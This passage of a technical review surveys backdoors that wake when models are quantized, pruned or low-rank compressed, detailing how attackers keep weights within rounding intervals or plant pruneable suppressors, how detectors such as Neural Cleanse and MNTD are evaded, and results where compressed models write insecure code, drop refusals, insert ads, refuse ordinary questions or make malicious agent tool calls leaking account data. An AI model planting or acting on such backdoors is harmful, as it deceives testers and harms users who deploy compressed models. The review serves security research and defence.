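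Changing how the tool rounds the weights can matter more. Some quantizers use one scale for a whole layer, and others use a separate scale for each filter. In *Qu-ANTI-zation*, backdoors trained for separate scales also worked with a single scale, but not the other way round. Separate scales are the default in the popular frameworks, so an attacker who uses the default gets the version that transfers. Two quantizers that limit the effect of outliers left attack success at about 99% at 8 bits and a little over 70% at 4 bits. With a third, which chooses its scales to minimise rounding error, attack success was about 25% when the quantizer also clipped extreme activations and 88% when it didn't.

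The studies disagree about whether random noise weakens these backdoors. *Qu-ANTI-zation* added noise as large as the rounding error to the weights before quantization, and attack success stayed at about 99%. Ma and colleagues found that even small amounts of noise weakened their backdoor, because a stored value of 54 might become 53 or 55, and they recommend noise as a defence that needs few resources. The results probably differ because their backdoor depends on one exact set of stored values, while the *Qu-ANTI-zation* model had learned to work at several bit-widths. But too much noise can make even Ma and colleagues' attack more successful. As they increased the noise, attack success fell and then rose again, because the noise had begun to undo the fine-tuning that hid the backdoor. The full-precision model then responded to the trigger too.

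A backdoor can also persist when a user retrains only part of a model. *Qu-ANTI-zation* retrained the last layer of a backdoored Tiny ImageNet classifier for CIFAR-10, as a user with little data might. After quantization, the new classifier labeled 70% of images with the trigger as "bird". The attacker had chosen a different class, so the trigger still had a strong effect but no longer gave the attacker control of the result.

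### Detection with Neural Cleanse and MNTD

Neural Cleanse looks for a backdoor by trying to reconstruct its trigger. For each class, it uses gradients to find the smallest pattern that makes the model assign images from other classes to that one. If one class needs a much smaller pattern than the rest, it is probably the target of a backdoor. MNTD (Meta Neural Trojan Detection) learns from examples instead. Tian and colleagues trained 4,096 classifiers for each combination of network and dataset, half of them with ordinary backdoors, and then trained a further classifier to use their behaviour to tell the two halves apart.

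Tian and colleagues also developed a "distilled" version of the attack to make their dormant backdoors harder to find. It trains the full-precision model to copy all the class probabilities of a clean model, including on images altered to bring out differences between the two models. Their figures above come from this version unless stated otherwise.

They measured detection with the AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing gives 0.5. Neural Cleanse scored 0.8 to 1.0 on ordinary backdoors, but only 0.18 to 0.60 on the distilled quantization backdoors before quantization. MNTD did somewhat better. At a threshold that flags at most a tenth of clean models, it detected 24% to 68% of the distilled quantization backdoors, depending on the network and dataset, compared with 36% to 98%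 of ordinary ones. Some dormant backdoors can therefore be detected, which counts against Ma and colleagues' claim that a full-precision model with no backdoor effect will in principle pass every detector.

Those traces may come from preparing a model for compression rather than from the backdoor. On GTSRB, MNTD's AUC for the version without distillation was as low as 0.01, so it rated nearly every backdoored model as cleaner than the clean ones. Clean models trained for compression got similarly low scores. A tester who knew this could have caught almost all of the backdoored models by reversing MNTD's verdicts, but would also have flagged harmless models trained for compression.

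Detectors performed much better once the backdoors were active. MNTD's AUC on the quantized CIFAR-10 models was between 0.89 and 1.00. Tian and colleagues did not run Neural Cleanse on the quantized models because rounding blocks the gradients it needs. *Nearest is Not Dearest* (2024) says this limitation makes gradient-based defences largely infeasible on quantized models. On pruned models, which have normal gradients, Neural Cleanse's AUC was at least 0.78 in five of six cases and 0.18 in the other.

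Ma and colleagues could run Neural Cleanse on quantized models because their emulator does the integer arithmetic in floating point. Neural Cleanse flagged four of the nine models, but it also missed some ordinary backdoors at full precision, so quantization only partly explains the misses. MNTD failed on the quantized models, possibly because it had learned from continuous scores and these models produce whole-number scores in a limited range. STRIP, which blends each input with other material and checks whether the label stays suspiciously constant, did separate images with the trigger from ordinary ones after quantization. The researchers then made a backdoor that responded to the trigger only on images from certain classes. Its attack success in the quantized model was 97.5%, and STRIP, Neural Cleanse, MNTD and a fourth detector, ABS, all missed it. The backdoor is active in the deployed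 model, but a detector tested there can still miss it if the detector doesn't suit both the type of backdoor and the number format.

### Attackers who don't publish the model

The attacker may not need to control the whole training process. *Qu-ANTI-zation* simulated federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model on their own data and send only their weight updates to a central server. The attacker controlled 5 of 100 participants and waited until the model was reasonably accurate before sending malicious updates. Over the next 350 rounds, attack success rose from 20% to 81% in the 4-bit version but stayed below 20% at full precision. A secure server combines the updates without seeing them individually, so it would have had difficulty identifying the malicious participants.

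*Data Poisoning Quantization Backdoor Attack* requires even less access. Its attacker only contributes poisoned training data and knows nothing about the victim's model, so the attack depends mostly on the design of the trigger pattern. An honest publisher could therefore unknowingly release a model with a dormant backdoor.

### How large a change a backdoor needs

The experiments show that small changes to the weights can activate a backdoor, but not how small those changes can be. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (Evans and Tanner, 2026) derives limits on their size.

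Their exact result concerns a change to one layer. Let z be the list of numbers entering the layer for a particular image, and d the change in the layer's output that would lead to the new label. The smallest change to the layer's weights that produces d has size

‖ΔW‖ = ‖d‖ / ‖z‖

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squares. If z is (3, 4), its size is 5, and an output change of size 0.5 needs a weight change of at least 0.1. Finding d means working backwards from the desired scores through the later layers, so those layers must be reversible near the current values. Many common operations aren't, and the formula then gives at best an upper limit on the minimum. In a small five-layer network that met the condition, Evans and Tanner also searched for the change by training. Whenever training changed the label, the weights had moved by more than the theoretical minimum. The closest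 case was 0.110 against 0.104.

They also proved that allowing changes in more layers never increases the total change required. Quantization and pruning usually alter many layers at once, so an attacker who uses them may need less total change than the single-layer minimum.

A second, looser result covers changes to any number of layers. Let γ be the margin, the amount by which the correct class's score exceeds that of its closest rival. Let L be a limit on how far the scores can move per unit of change in the weights θ. The label can change only if

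γ ≤ √2 · L · ‖Δθ‖

The factor √2 covers the worst case, in which the correct class's score falls and the rival class's score rises by the same amount. If the weight change is too small to satisfy the inequality, compression can't change that image's predicted label.

Evans and Tanner tested this bound on one image with a ResNet18 whose backdoor was meant to wake under pruning. The margin was 2.55 and L was about 564, so no weight change smaller than about 0.0032 could alter the label. The weight change stayed below that limit with 10% of the weights pruned and exceeded it with 11%. The label didn't change until 17%, when the weights had moved by 0.0914, nearly 30 times the limit, so the bound held but was very cautious.

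The calculation is also hard to use as a defence. It applies to one image at a time, and the user would need the margins of images with the trigger, which the user doesn't have. Evans and Tanner estimated L from the model's sensitivity at its current weights, but L could be higher at other points between the original and the compressed version. The 10% figure is guaranteed only if the estimate holds across that whole range.

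### Low-rank compression

The same work adds low-rank compression as a third kind of compression that can activate a backdoor. Any table of weights is a sum of simple patterns, each with a strength, and low-rank compression keeps only the strongest. When it drops patterns from the last layer, an image's label changes if those patterns contributed more than the image's entire margin. For example, if the margin is 1.5 and the dropped patterns contributed 2.0, the new margin is −0.5. An attacker can therefore train weak patterns that matter little for ordinary images but decide the label when the trigger is present.

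Evans and Tanner trained three networks on CIFAR-10 with a joint objective. Reducing the last layer from ten patterns to eight raised attack success from about 10%, the baseline for ten classes, to between 96% and 98%. Clean accuracy fell by less than one point. On Tiny ImageNet, reducing the patterns from 200 to 190 raised attack success from under 1% to about 99%.

These are proofs of concept, because a user would have little reason to compress a model this way. The last layer is a small part of most networks. In ResNet18 it normally has 512 inputs, so for 200 classes it contains 102,400 weights. Storing 190 patterns separately would take more space, at 135,280 numbers.

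Evans and Tanner also tried a language model, Phi-2, and could activate its backdoor by pruning. Reducing the rank from 2,560 to 1,500, which is closer to what a user might do to save memory, raised attack success from 45.5% to 86.0% and lowered clean accuracy from 84.0% to 77.5%. The backdoor was not dormant before compression, since the trigger already worked almost half the time.

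## Language models that turn malicious when quantized

An attacker can do more with a language model than with an image classifier, where a backdoor produces a wrong label. Quantizing a language model can activate behavior that affects most of its answers, such as writing insecure code or inserting advertisements. Most of the attacks below need no trigger in the prompt.

### Why a test of the original does not certify the quantized model

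The attacks rest on a short argument:

1. Quantization turns many different full-precision models into the same stored model.
2. Two full-precision models that share a stored model can behave differently.
3. The stored model can't behave like both of them, so good behaviour at full precision doesn't guarantee good behaviour after quantization.

Many full-precision models quantize to the same stored model because each weight can vary within its rounding interval without changing its stored value. Dardini and colleagues call the set of full-precision models that share a stored model an equivalence class. For plain rounding, this class is a box with one dimension per weight, whose sides are the weights' rounding intervals.

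They also prove that models inside the box don't all behave the same. If a weight affects the model's output on some input, moving it within its rounding interval while every other weight stays fixed changes that output smoothly, so at least two models in the box give different outputs. Even a small move can change which answer the model gives if two answers were nearly tied. But the proof guarantees only some difference, which could be trivial. Experiments are needed to tell whether the box around a malicious model also contains a convincingly well-behaved one.

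Suppose a toy model adds three weights. It carries out a harmful request if the sum is positive and refuses if it is negative. The weights are 0.26, −0.14 and −0.14, so the sum is −0.02 and the model refuses. A quantizer with a step of 0.1 rounds them to 0.3, −0.1 and −0.1, so the sum becomes +0.1 and the model complies.

The rounding intervals here run from 0.25 to 0.35 for the positive weight and from −0.15 to −0.05 for each negative weight. The full-precision sum can therefore be anywhere between −0.05 and 0.25 without changing what the quantizer stores. Any model within these intervals that has a negative sum refuses at full precision, and so passes a test there, but complies after quantization. The deception is limited because no such model can refuse by a margin of more than 0.05.

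In the toy model, all three rounding errors are +0.04 and shift the sum in the same direction. In a real language model, as in an image classifier, an attacker has to search for rounding errors that combine in this way.

### The three stages of the 2024 attack

In 2024, Egashira and colleagues carried out this search for language models, building on the method Ma and colleagues had used for image classifiers. They first fine-tuned a model to misbehave, mixing in some ordinary examples so that it remained useful. The quantized version of this model misbehaved too.

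Next, they compute the rounding interval of every weight. The attack covers LLM.int8(), NF4 and FP4, another 4-bit type. All three divide each weight by s, the largest absolute weight in its block, and match the result to the nearest of a fixed list of levels α₁, α₂, α₃ and so on between −1 and 1. A weight w stored at level αⱼ stays at that level as long as

s(αⱼ₋₁ + αⱼ)/2 < w < s(αⱼ + αⱼ₊₁)/2

The limits are the midpoints between neighbouring levels, multiplied by s. If s is 0.8 and three neighbouring levels are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, a weight stored as level 0.2 can have an original value between 0.12 and 0.20. The attacker freezes the largest weight in each block, because changing it would change s and move every limit in the block.

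Finally, the attacker retrains the full-precision model to behave well, using projected gradient descent. After each training step, this method moves any weight that has left its interval back to the nearest limit:

new w = clip(w − ηg, lower limit, upper limit)

where g is the gradient and η is the step size. If a step would take the weight above from 0.125 to 0.115, clipping puts it at 0.12. The finished model is certain to quantize to the same malicious model as before. There is no such certainty that training will find good behaviour inside the box.

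Clipping was essential to the attack in a test with StarCoder-1b, a small coding model. With clipping, the attacked full-precision model wrote secure code at least 53.2 percentage points more often than any of its quantized versions. When the researchers retrained without clipping, the gap disappeared because the quantized models also wrote secure code. Ma and colleagues had also used an extra training term to keep the quantized weights in place. Adding this term to the retraining with clipping widened the gap to 56.9 points but increased the retraining time from 84 minutes to more than 41 hours.

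### Insecure code, refusals and advertising

Egashira and colleagues tested three kinds of misbehaviour. For insecure code, they trained on four kinds of Python vulnerability and used an automatic code analyser to count how many of the model's completions were free of them. For needless refusals, they asked 1,500 ordinary questions and had GPT-4 judge whether the model declined to answer and gave a reason. For advertising, they counted how many answers to the same kind of question mentioned McDonald's.

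| Measure | Model | Original | Attacked, full precision | LLM.int8() | FP4 | NF4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure code | StarCoder-3b | 70.5% | 82.6% | 2.8% | 7.2% | 5.6% |
| Secure code | Phi-2 | 78.2% | 98.0% | 18.5% | 17.9% | 22.2% |
| Needless refusals | Phi-2 | 0.5% | 0.7% | 24.9% | 23.4% | 29.3% |
| Needless refusals | Gemma-2b | 0.2% | 0.7% | 25.9% | 39.1% | 30.5% |
| McDonald's mentions | Phi-2 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 43.4% | 35.7% | 45.3% |
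| McDonald's mentions | Gemma-2b | 0% | 0.1% | 74.5% | 74.7% | 65.9% |

In both coding examples, the attacked model at full precision is more secure than the original, so a security test would make it more attractive to download. Capability tests wouldn't raise much suspicion either. StarCoder-3b solved 20.2% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, before the attack. The attacked model solved 23.6% at full precision and between 19.5% and 20.9% once quantized.

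The attack on each model in the table works under all three quantizers, so the model's weights had to stay in the overlap of three sets of intervals. That overlap can't be wider than the narrow intervals of the 8-bit quantizer, yet it was wide enough for the model to behave benignly before quantization and maliciously after. Wider intervals do seem to help the attacker. Phi-2 has more large weights than StarCoder-1b, which gives its blocks larger scales and makes its intervals almost twice as wide. The largest gap in secure code was 80.1 points for Phi-2 and 56.3 for StarCoder-1b. But these are only two models, and they differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't establish that wider intervals caused the larger gap.

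Safety training did not prevent the attack. After the attack, Phi-3-mini, a safety-trained chat model, mentioned McDonald's in 0.3% of its answers at full precision, but in 72.3% under LLM.int8() and about half under the 4-bit types. This is a mild test of safety training, however, because such training isn't meant to stop a model from mentioning brands.

### Removing a chat model's refusals

Dong, Li and Guo (2025), in *Durable Quantization Conditioned Misalignment Attack on Large Language Models*, introduced Q-Misalign, an attack that makes a chat model stop refusing harmful requests once it is quantized. The method first fine-tunes the model to comply with such requests, then retrains it to refuse them at full precision while keeping the quantized version compliant. They tested three models of between 1.8 and 7 billion weights on AdvBench, a standard set of harmful instructions. The largest,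 Llama-2-7b-chat, complied with at most 1% of requests at full precision and at least 95% after quantization. All three quantized models still complied with at least 95% of requests after the addition of a safety prompt with example answers, a simple precaution that a user might take.

A user may also fine-tune a downloaded model before quantizing it, which can push weights out of their intervals. When Dong and colleagues applied the 2024 method to InternLM2, a 1.8-billion-weight chat model, and then fine-tuned it on Alpaca, a set of general instructions, the quantized model's compliance with harmful requests fell from 94% to 29%. To avoid this, Q-Misalign compares how far each weight moves during harmful and harmless fine-tuning, and hides the attack in weights that move mainly during harmful fine-tuning, on the assumption that a user's fine-tuning won't change them much. After the same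 fine-tuning on Alpaca, the quantized model still complied with 65% of harmful requests.

That advantage nearly disappeared with more fine-tuning. In a longer experiment with the same model and instructions, compliance after one pass through the data was 78% with Q-Misalign and 44% with the 2024 method, but after five passes it was 11% and 8%. Ordinary fine-tuning can therefore erase these backdoors, though a small amount may not be enough. Q-Misalign also prepares a model for only one quantizer at a time.

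### GGUF and the loss of exact intervals

The 2024 attack did not cover GGUF. *Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) extended it to the "k-quants", a family of GGUF types that includes Q4_K_M. The person who activates the backdoor is then likely to be an innocent volunteer who quantizes the model and uploads the result for others.

A k-quant takes 256 weights at a time, called a superblock, and divides them into 8 or 16 subblocks. For each subblock, it looks for the scale and offset that minimise

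Σ uᵢ(xᵢ − (Qᵢ · scale + offset))²

where xᵢ is a weight, Qᵢ is its low-bit code and uᵢ is its importance, which depends on the size of the weight. The quantizer tries several slightly different scales, rounds the weights with each one, and then refits the scale and offset to the rounded codes. To save more space, it also rounds the scales and offsets, using numbers shared by the whole superblock. It computes the final codes from these rounded values. Some of the types leave out the offset.

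The attacker can't find exact rounding intervals for such a quantizer because every weight in a subblock helps to determine the scale. For example, three equally important weights of 1.0, 2.0 and 3.0, with codes 1, 2 and 3 and no offset, have a best scale of 1. If the attacker changes the last weight to 3.4 and leaves its code at 3, the best scale becomes (1 + 4 + 10.2)/14, or about 1.09. The border between codes 1 and 2 then moves from 1.5 to about 1.63, although the weights near it haven't changed. With simpler quantizers, the attacker could prevent this by freezing one weight per block, but here the attacker would have to freeze all the weights.

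Egashira and colleagues accept intervals that only probably preserve the codes. They quantize the malicious model, restore its weights, and let each original weight move only towards its restored value. If a weight of 0.137 is restored as 0.14, its interval runs from 0.137 to 0.14. Moving the weight within this interval reduces its rounding error, so its code is unlikely to change.

The researchers also freeze the largest and smallest weights in each subblock, along with the subblocks that determine the superblock's shared numbers. This leaves 75% to 82% of the weights free to change. When Llama 3.1 8B was quantized with Q4_K_M, the advertising attack put McDonald's into 4.7% of its answers without freezing and 78.1% with it.

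This version of the attack no longer guarantees that retraining leaves the quantized model unchanged. Even when the rounded scales and offsets stay fixed, only about 80% of the weights keep their codes, so the user gets a model that is close to the malicious one but not identical. Staying within the equivalence class is therefore sufficient for an attack but not necessary, because the quantized model only has to stay close to the malicious one.

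Error-based intervals are also narrower than exact ones. The researchers could compute both for LLM.int8() and NF4, and the exact intervals were three to four times as wide. For a 3-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model under LLM.int8(), retraining raised the share of secure code at full precision to 87.9% within exact intervals and 73.5% within error-based ones. The original model's share was 69.3%, so retraining within the narrower intervals still hid the attack.

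Targeting several GGUF types at once can also leave a weight no room to change. If one type restores 0.137 as 0.14 and another as 0.13, the intervals run from 0.137 to 0.14 and from 0.13 to 0.137, so they share only 0.137. The researchers therefore widen the shorter intervals, assuming that a weight already close to its restored value can move slightly in either direction without changing its code.

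They attacked nine types together in Llama 3.1 8B, with the following results:

| Measure | Full precision | Least affected type | Most affected type | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure code | 100.0% | 44.4% (Q4_K_S) | 11.3% (Q3_K_S) | 88.7 points |
| McDonald's mentions | 0.9% | 23.9% (Q3_K_S) | 85.9% (Q5_K_S) | 85.0 points |
| Needless refusals | 1.6% | 21.1% (Q3_K_S) | 31.7% (Q3_K_L) | 30.1 points |

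The largest difference for each of the three behaviours comes from a different quantization type, so no single download would show all three. Q3_K_S was the most affected type for insecure code but the least affected for the other two behaviours, so a user can't avoid the problem by avoiding one type. Using more bits didn't make the model safe either, as only 30.8% of its code was secure under Q6_K, the most precise of the nine types.

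The method also reduced refusals. In four small chat models prepared for Q4_K_M, harmful requests succeeded 0% to 14.7% of the time at full precision and 75.0% to 93.7% of the time after quantization.

### Contrastive training

Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Contrastive Learning for LLM Quantization Attacks*, return to LLM.int8(), FP4 and NF4 but change how the attacker trains the model. The 2024 attack raises the probability of whichever answer the attacker wants at each stage. Song and colleagues also lower the probability of the opposite answer. When they make the model malicious, they minimise

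max(0, αH − βB + m) + λH²

where H and B are the model's penalties on a harmful and a harmless answer to the same prompt. A smaller penalty means a more probable answer. The numbers α, β and λ are weights, and m is the gap the attacker wants. With α and β both 1, m = 2, H = 1.5 and B = 2.5, the first part equals 1, so training continues to push the two answers apart. Once B reaches 3.5, the first part is zero. In the later stage, which makes the full-precision model behave well, H and B change places and clipping keeps the weights in their intervals.

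Both parts of the formula matter. In a test of the advertising attack on a 1-billion-weight model, training the misbehavior with only the first part gave a 0% attack success rate, because a model can produce the required gap between the two answers while giving both a low probability. Using only the second part gave 27% to 45% after quantization, depending on the quantizer and the retraining. Using both gave 76% to 83%.

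Song and colleagues compared their contrastive training attack with their own runs of the two earlier methods on Llama-3.2-3B under NF4. For needless refusals, contrastive training had a success rate of 72.7%, compared with 25.3% for the 2024 method and 17.3% for Q-Misalign. For advertisements, the rates were 69.4%, 23.3% and 24.4%, respectively. The differences were smaller for harmful requests, where the rates were 96.2%, 88.9% and 77.3%. At full precision, the attacked model's success rate was at most 2.5% on all three tasks. Across four models, the highest rates were 86.0% for refusals, 92.4% for advertisements and 97.7% for harmful requests.

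These comparisons probably show a real improvement, but its size depends on the model. With Gemma-2b, the 2024 method had already produced advertisements in about 75% of answers. The figures for harmful requests may be too high, because Song and colleagues counted an answer as harmful if it lacked phrases such as "I am sorry", so nonsense would count too.

### Agents that need working tool calls

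An agent is a language model connected to tools such as a search engine or a payment system. The model writes a tool call, which names a tool and its inputs in a fixed format, and other software runs it. A malicious call can therefore do damage before anyone reads it.

Liu and Yan (2026), in *AGENTQ*, found that the 2024 method works poorly on agents. They trained Qwen3.5-4B to make malicious tool calls when the prompt contained a trigger. The model made none of these calls at full precision, but made them in 93% to 100% of tests after quantization. However, the quantized model was nearly useless. On ordinary requests that needed one tool call, it made about five, which a user would soon notice.

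Better retraining can't solve this problem. Clipping locks in the quantized model when the attacker computes the intervals, so later training changes only the full-precision version. Liu and Yan confirmed this when they trained the attacked model to imitate a clean one during the last stage and the quantized model still made more than four calls on average.

They instead limit the damage while planting the backdoor, by putting the malicious behaviour into a small adapter that covers roughly the first two-thirds of the layers. They then merge the adapter into the model and leave the later layers unchanged. This lowered the average to 1.8 calls on the same ordinary requests, which is still too many but makes the agent far more usable.

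They then tested three attacks on six models with 1.5 to 9 billion weights. The attacks were meant to make a model do one of three things: add a call to a diagnostic tool, copy an identifier from the prompt into a call, or recommend a particular travel company. No attack succeeded at full precision, but success rates after quantization ranged from 76% to 100%. These rates are for the most effective of three quantizers in each case, so they might be lower with a different one. Most models kept at least 85% of their original score on ordinary tasks, and the lowest kept 71%.

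An outsider could also put the trigger in something the agent reads. In one test, a quantized 9-billion-parameter agent made the malicious call in all 30 runs in which a tool's output contained the trigger. In a simulated banking task, an agent copied private account information into an outgoing transaction.

The evidence that the diagnostic-tool attack depends on quantization is much more consistent than the evidence that it depends on its trigger. In the main tests, no model called the diagnostic tool without the trigger, but Liu and Yan explain that those tests did not offer the tool in trigger-free requests and so could not have revealed the problem. In a case study, they asked a 9-billion-weight model an ordinary investment question without the trigger, and the NF4 version called the tool in all ten runs while the 16-bit version never did. They also found malicious calls after a clean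 search result in all ten runs of the case study, but they report none after clean tool outputs in the 30-run experiment.

### Translations that swap friend and enemy

Dardini and colleagues applied the three-stage method to two translation models, M2M100 and NLLB-200, which have about 1.2 and 1.3 billion weights. Unlike the models above, these have separate parts for reading the source text and writing the translation. The attack made them swap the words for friend and enemy when translating military messages from English into Ukrainian. For example, "enemy confirmed" became "ally confirmed".

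At full precision, neither NLLB-200 nor M2M100 swapped any of the tested words. Under NF4, NLLB-200 swapped 82.3% and M2M100 swapped 85.0%. Under LLM.int8(), they swapped 56.0% and 83.3%, respectively. The messages came from templates with a small vocabulary, which probably made the swaps easier to learn than they would be in real radio traffic.

The attack also lowered the model's BLEU score at full precision by 5 to 6 points. BLEU measures how closely a translation matches a reference, on a scale from 0 to 100. A buyer who compared the model with the original might notice the drop, but might miss it if they only checked that the translations were usable.

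In a separate experiment, Dardini and colleagues gave two 1-billion-weight language models a hidden political slant. On a scale from 0 to 1, a classifier scored the quantized models' summaries 0.22 to 0.33 further to the right than those of the full-precision models. The researchers had retrained the full-precision models on left-leaning text, so those models may not have been neutral, and the scores show only how far apart the two versions were.

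### When the user picks a different quantizer

An attack that uses the overlap of several quantizers' intervals will survive all of them, but it may fail on a quantizer outside that group, whose borders may be elsewhere. Suppose a malicious weight is 0.142 and retraining moves it to 0.137. An 8-bit quantizer with a step of 0.02 rounds both to 0.14, so the attack survives. A 4-bit quantizer with neighbouring levels at 0.10 and 0.18 has a border at 0.14, so it rounds the malicious weight to 0.18 but the retrained one to 0.10. If this happens to enough weights, the quantized model keeps the good behaviour from retraining.

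Dardini and colleagues tested whether attacks built for LLM.int8() carry over to three 4-bit quantizers. NLLB-200 swapped 84.0% of friend-or-enemy words under LLM.int8(), 46.3% under NF4 and 5.1% under both FP4 and INT4, a 4-bit integer type. M2M100 swapped 86.4% under LLM.int8() and between 5% and 7% under each of the others. NLLB-200's results differed widely among the 4-bit quantizers, so the number of bits doesn't determine whether an attack carries over.

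Each figure comes from a single run, and NLLB-200's rate under LLM.int8() was 56.0% in one experiment and 84.0% in the other. Moderate differences may therefore mean little, but the drops to around 5% are much larger than that 28-point gap.

For the political models, a simple ratio of scores can exaggerate transfer between quantizers. Dardini and colleagues measured how strongly each model favoured right-leaning text, with 1 as neutral. Llama-3.2-1B scored 1.288 under LLM.int8() and 0.877 under NF4. The NF4 score is below 1, so the model no longer leaned right, even though that score is 68% of the LLM.int8() score. Measured from the neutral point, none of the rightward lean carried over to any 4-bit quantizer for Llama, and at most 8% did for the other model, Gemma-3-1B.

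An attacker can sometimes raise the swap rate by leaving parts of the model out of the final retraining. When Dardini and colleagues did this with NLLB-200's word representations and output layer, the swap rate under NF4 rose from 46.3% to 71.8%. The same change raised M2M100's rate only from 5.5% to 7.3%.

Attacks on quantizers that use sample data have had mixed results. Liu and Yan reached 87% attack success with AWQ but zero with GPTQ. AWQ rounds each weight separately after setting the scales. GPTQ adjusts the weights it hasn't rounded yet, so a weight can stay inside its interval and still receive a different code. Before retraining, the malicious model still misbehaved under GPTQ, which suggests that the attack failed because the intervals didn't reliably predict GPTQ's rounding, not because GPTQ removed the malicious behaviour.

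GPTQ isn't a dependable defence, though. When Egashira and colleagues used error-based intervals against it in 2025, the share of a 1.5-billion-weight model's code that was secure fell from 96.0% to 42.6%. The advertising attack barely worked, and McDonald's appeared in 1.1% of answers. *Widening the Gap* presents an attack that works on AWQ, GPTQ and more GGUF types. It plants very large weights, which make neighbouring weights round to zero.

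## Attacks in which compression removes a suppressing part

In these attacks, the attacker trains one part of the model to misbehave and a second part, the suppressor, to cancel the misbehaviour, then relies on compression to disable the suppressor. An attack that keeps weights inside rounding intervals works only if the attacker can predict how the user's quantizer will round the weights. Attacks that use a suppressor need a much less precise prediction.

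Suppose a toy model adds up eleven weights and carries out a harmful request if the sum is positive. One weight is 0.5 and the other ten are −0.06 each, so the sum is −0.1 and the model refuses. A pruning tool that removes the ten smallest weights leaves 0.5, and the model complies. The attacker only had to guess that the tool would remove the small weights. The refusal can also be stronger than in the rounding example, where interval width limited it. With twenty small weights instead of ten, the sum before pruning would be −0.7.

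### How pruning tools rank weights

Tian and colleagues had already hidden a backdoor in image classifiers by suppressing it with filters that pruning would remove. In *Fewer Weights, More Problems*, Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to language models. They targeted three pruning methods available to users of vLLM, a popular program for running language models. Each method scores every weight and sets the lowest-scoring ones to zero.

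Magnitude pruning uses the absolute value |w| as the score. Wanda also takes account of the numbers that the weight multiplies when the model reads some sample text:

score = |w| · ‖x‖

where x is the list of those numbers. A weight of 0.05 whose inputs have size 10 scores 0.5, while a weight of 0.2 whose inputs have size 1 scores 0.2, so Wanda would remove the larger weight first.

SparseGPT has a more complicated score:

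score = w² / [(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹]ⱼⱼ

Here X contains all the layer's inputs for the sample text, j is the position of the input that the weight multiplies, I is the identity matrix and λ is a constant that keeps the inversion stable. If the inputs are uncorrelated and λ is zero, the score becomes w² · ‖x‖², the square of Wanda's score, so the two methods rank weights in the same order. SparseGPT also adjusts the weights it keeps, to keep the layer's output close to what it was before pruning.

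The attacker doesn't know which pruning method the user will choose, how many weights it will remove or what sample text it will use. But the three methods rank weights similarly, so the attacker can prepare for all of them by computing only Wanda scores.

### Planting the behaviour and its suppressor

The attacker first runs 512 samples of web text through a clean model and ranks its weights by Wanda score. The attacker then fine-tunes only the top half of the ranking on examples of the harmful behaviour, and afterwards trains only the bottom 1% or 5% to restore good behaviour. In both rounds of training, an extra penalty keeps the model's answers to ordinary instructions close to the original's.

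The attacker keeps the suppressor small because training raises the scores of the weights it changes. If the user removes the lowest-scoring 20% of the weights, a weight that started in the bottom 5% can rise well up the ranking and still be removed. Egashira and colleagues pruned the attacked models with text from Wikipedia, which the attacker had not used, and in most cases this removed more than 99% of the suppressor's weights.

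The size of the suppressor also depends on the behaviour it has to hide. Changing 1% of the weights was generally enough to make a model refuse harmful requests again, but getting a model that had learned to refuse ordinary questions to answer them again took at least 5%. The researchers suggest that refusing is easy to relearn because the original model had been trained to do it, while writing a useful answer is harder. A larger suppressor can weaken the attack, since pruned models complied with noticeably fewer harmful requests when it covered 10% of the weights.

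### Results by pruning method

The main tests covered five chat models with 7 to 9 billion weights and three behaviours: complying with harmful requests, refusing ordinary questions and mentioning McDonald's. An AI model judged the first two. The percentage after each method's name is the share of weights that method removed.

| Behaviour | Model | Before pruning | Magnitude 20% | Wanda 20% | Wanda 50% | SparseGPT 20% | SparseGPT 50% |
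|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful compliance | Qwen2.5-7B | 9.3% | 95.7% | 93.0% | 93.0% | 78.7% | 86.7% |
| Harmful compliance | Llama 3.1 8B | 2.0% | 92.3% | 93.3% | 92.3% | 22.0% | 36.0% |
| Needless refusals | Qwen2.5-7B | 1.1% | 93.9% | 93.7% | 98.4% | 51.3% | 67.8% |
| Needless refusals | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.5% | 95.5% | 93.0% | 97.3% | 70.4% | 78.3% |
| McDonald's mentions | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.1% | 92.2% | 75.5% | 99.5% | 24.9% | 62.1% |
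| McDonald's mentions | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.1% | 94.3% | 63.5% | 98.8% | 9.1% | 34.0% |

Pruning weakens refusals even without an attack, but by much less. Wanda at 50% raised a clean Qwen2.5-7B's compliance with harmful requests from 7.7% to 22.0%, compared with 93.0% for the attacked model.

Wanda at 50% activated every behaviour in all five models, with success rates of at least 80.7%. It did the same in a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion weights, where the lowest rate was 90.7%. SparseGPT was much less reliable, particularly for advertising. With it, Gemma-2-9B mentioned McDonald's in at most 9.4% of its answers, and Mistral-7B in at most 13.3%. The paper's claim that models consistently show strong malicious behaviour after any of the three methods is therefore too broad.

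In the advertising experiment on Llama, SparseGPT removed at least 99.5% of the suppressor's weights at both 20% and 50% sparsity, so poor predictions of which weights would be removed don't explain the weak results. A likelier explanation is the way SparseGPT adjusts the weights it keeps. The adjustment is meant to keep the layer's output close to the original. Because the suppressor contributed to that output, the adjustment can restore some of the suppressor's effect.

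Tests with other sample text fit this explanation. When the researchers replaced the Wikipedia text with harmful requests followed by refusals, harmful compliance under SparseGPT at 50% fell from 36.0% to 0.1% for Llama and from 86.7% to 3.7% for Qwen. Compliance stayed around 90% under Wanda, which uses the text only to rank weights. The refusal text lowered the SparseGPT models' average benchmark scores by 3 to 4 points, and a user would have to know which behaviour to guard against before choosing such text.

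An attacker who relies on pruning probably has fewer potential victims than one who relies on quantization, which usually offers a better trade-off between memory and accuracy. Pruning 50% of the weights with Wanda cut the average score of a clean Llama 3.1 8B on five benchmarks from 67.3% to 44.8%, a loss that many users wouldn't accept. Pruning 20% hardly affected the score, but it also saves little memory, because the file has to record which of the scattered weights remain.

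### Putting the suppressor back

The clearest evidence for the mechanism comes from restoring the suppressor after pruning. Egashira and colleagues took models pruned by 50% with Wanda and put back only the 5% of weights that formed the suppressor. Harmful compliance fell from 92.3% to 1.3% in Llama, from 80.7% to 5.0% in OLMo-2-7B and from 93.0% to 14.0% in Qwen.

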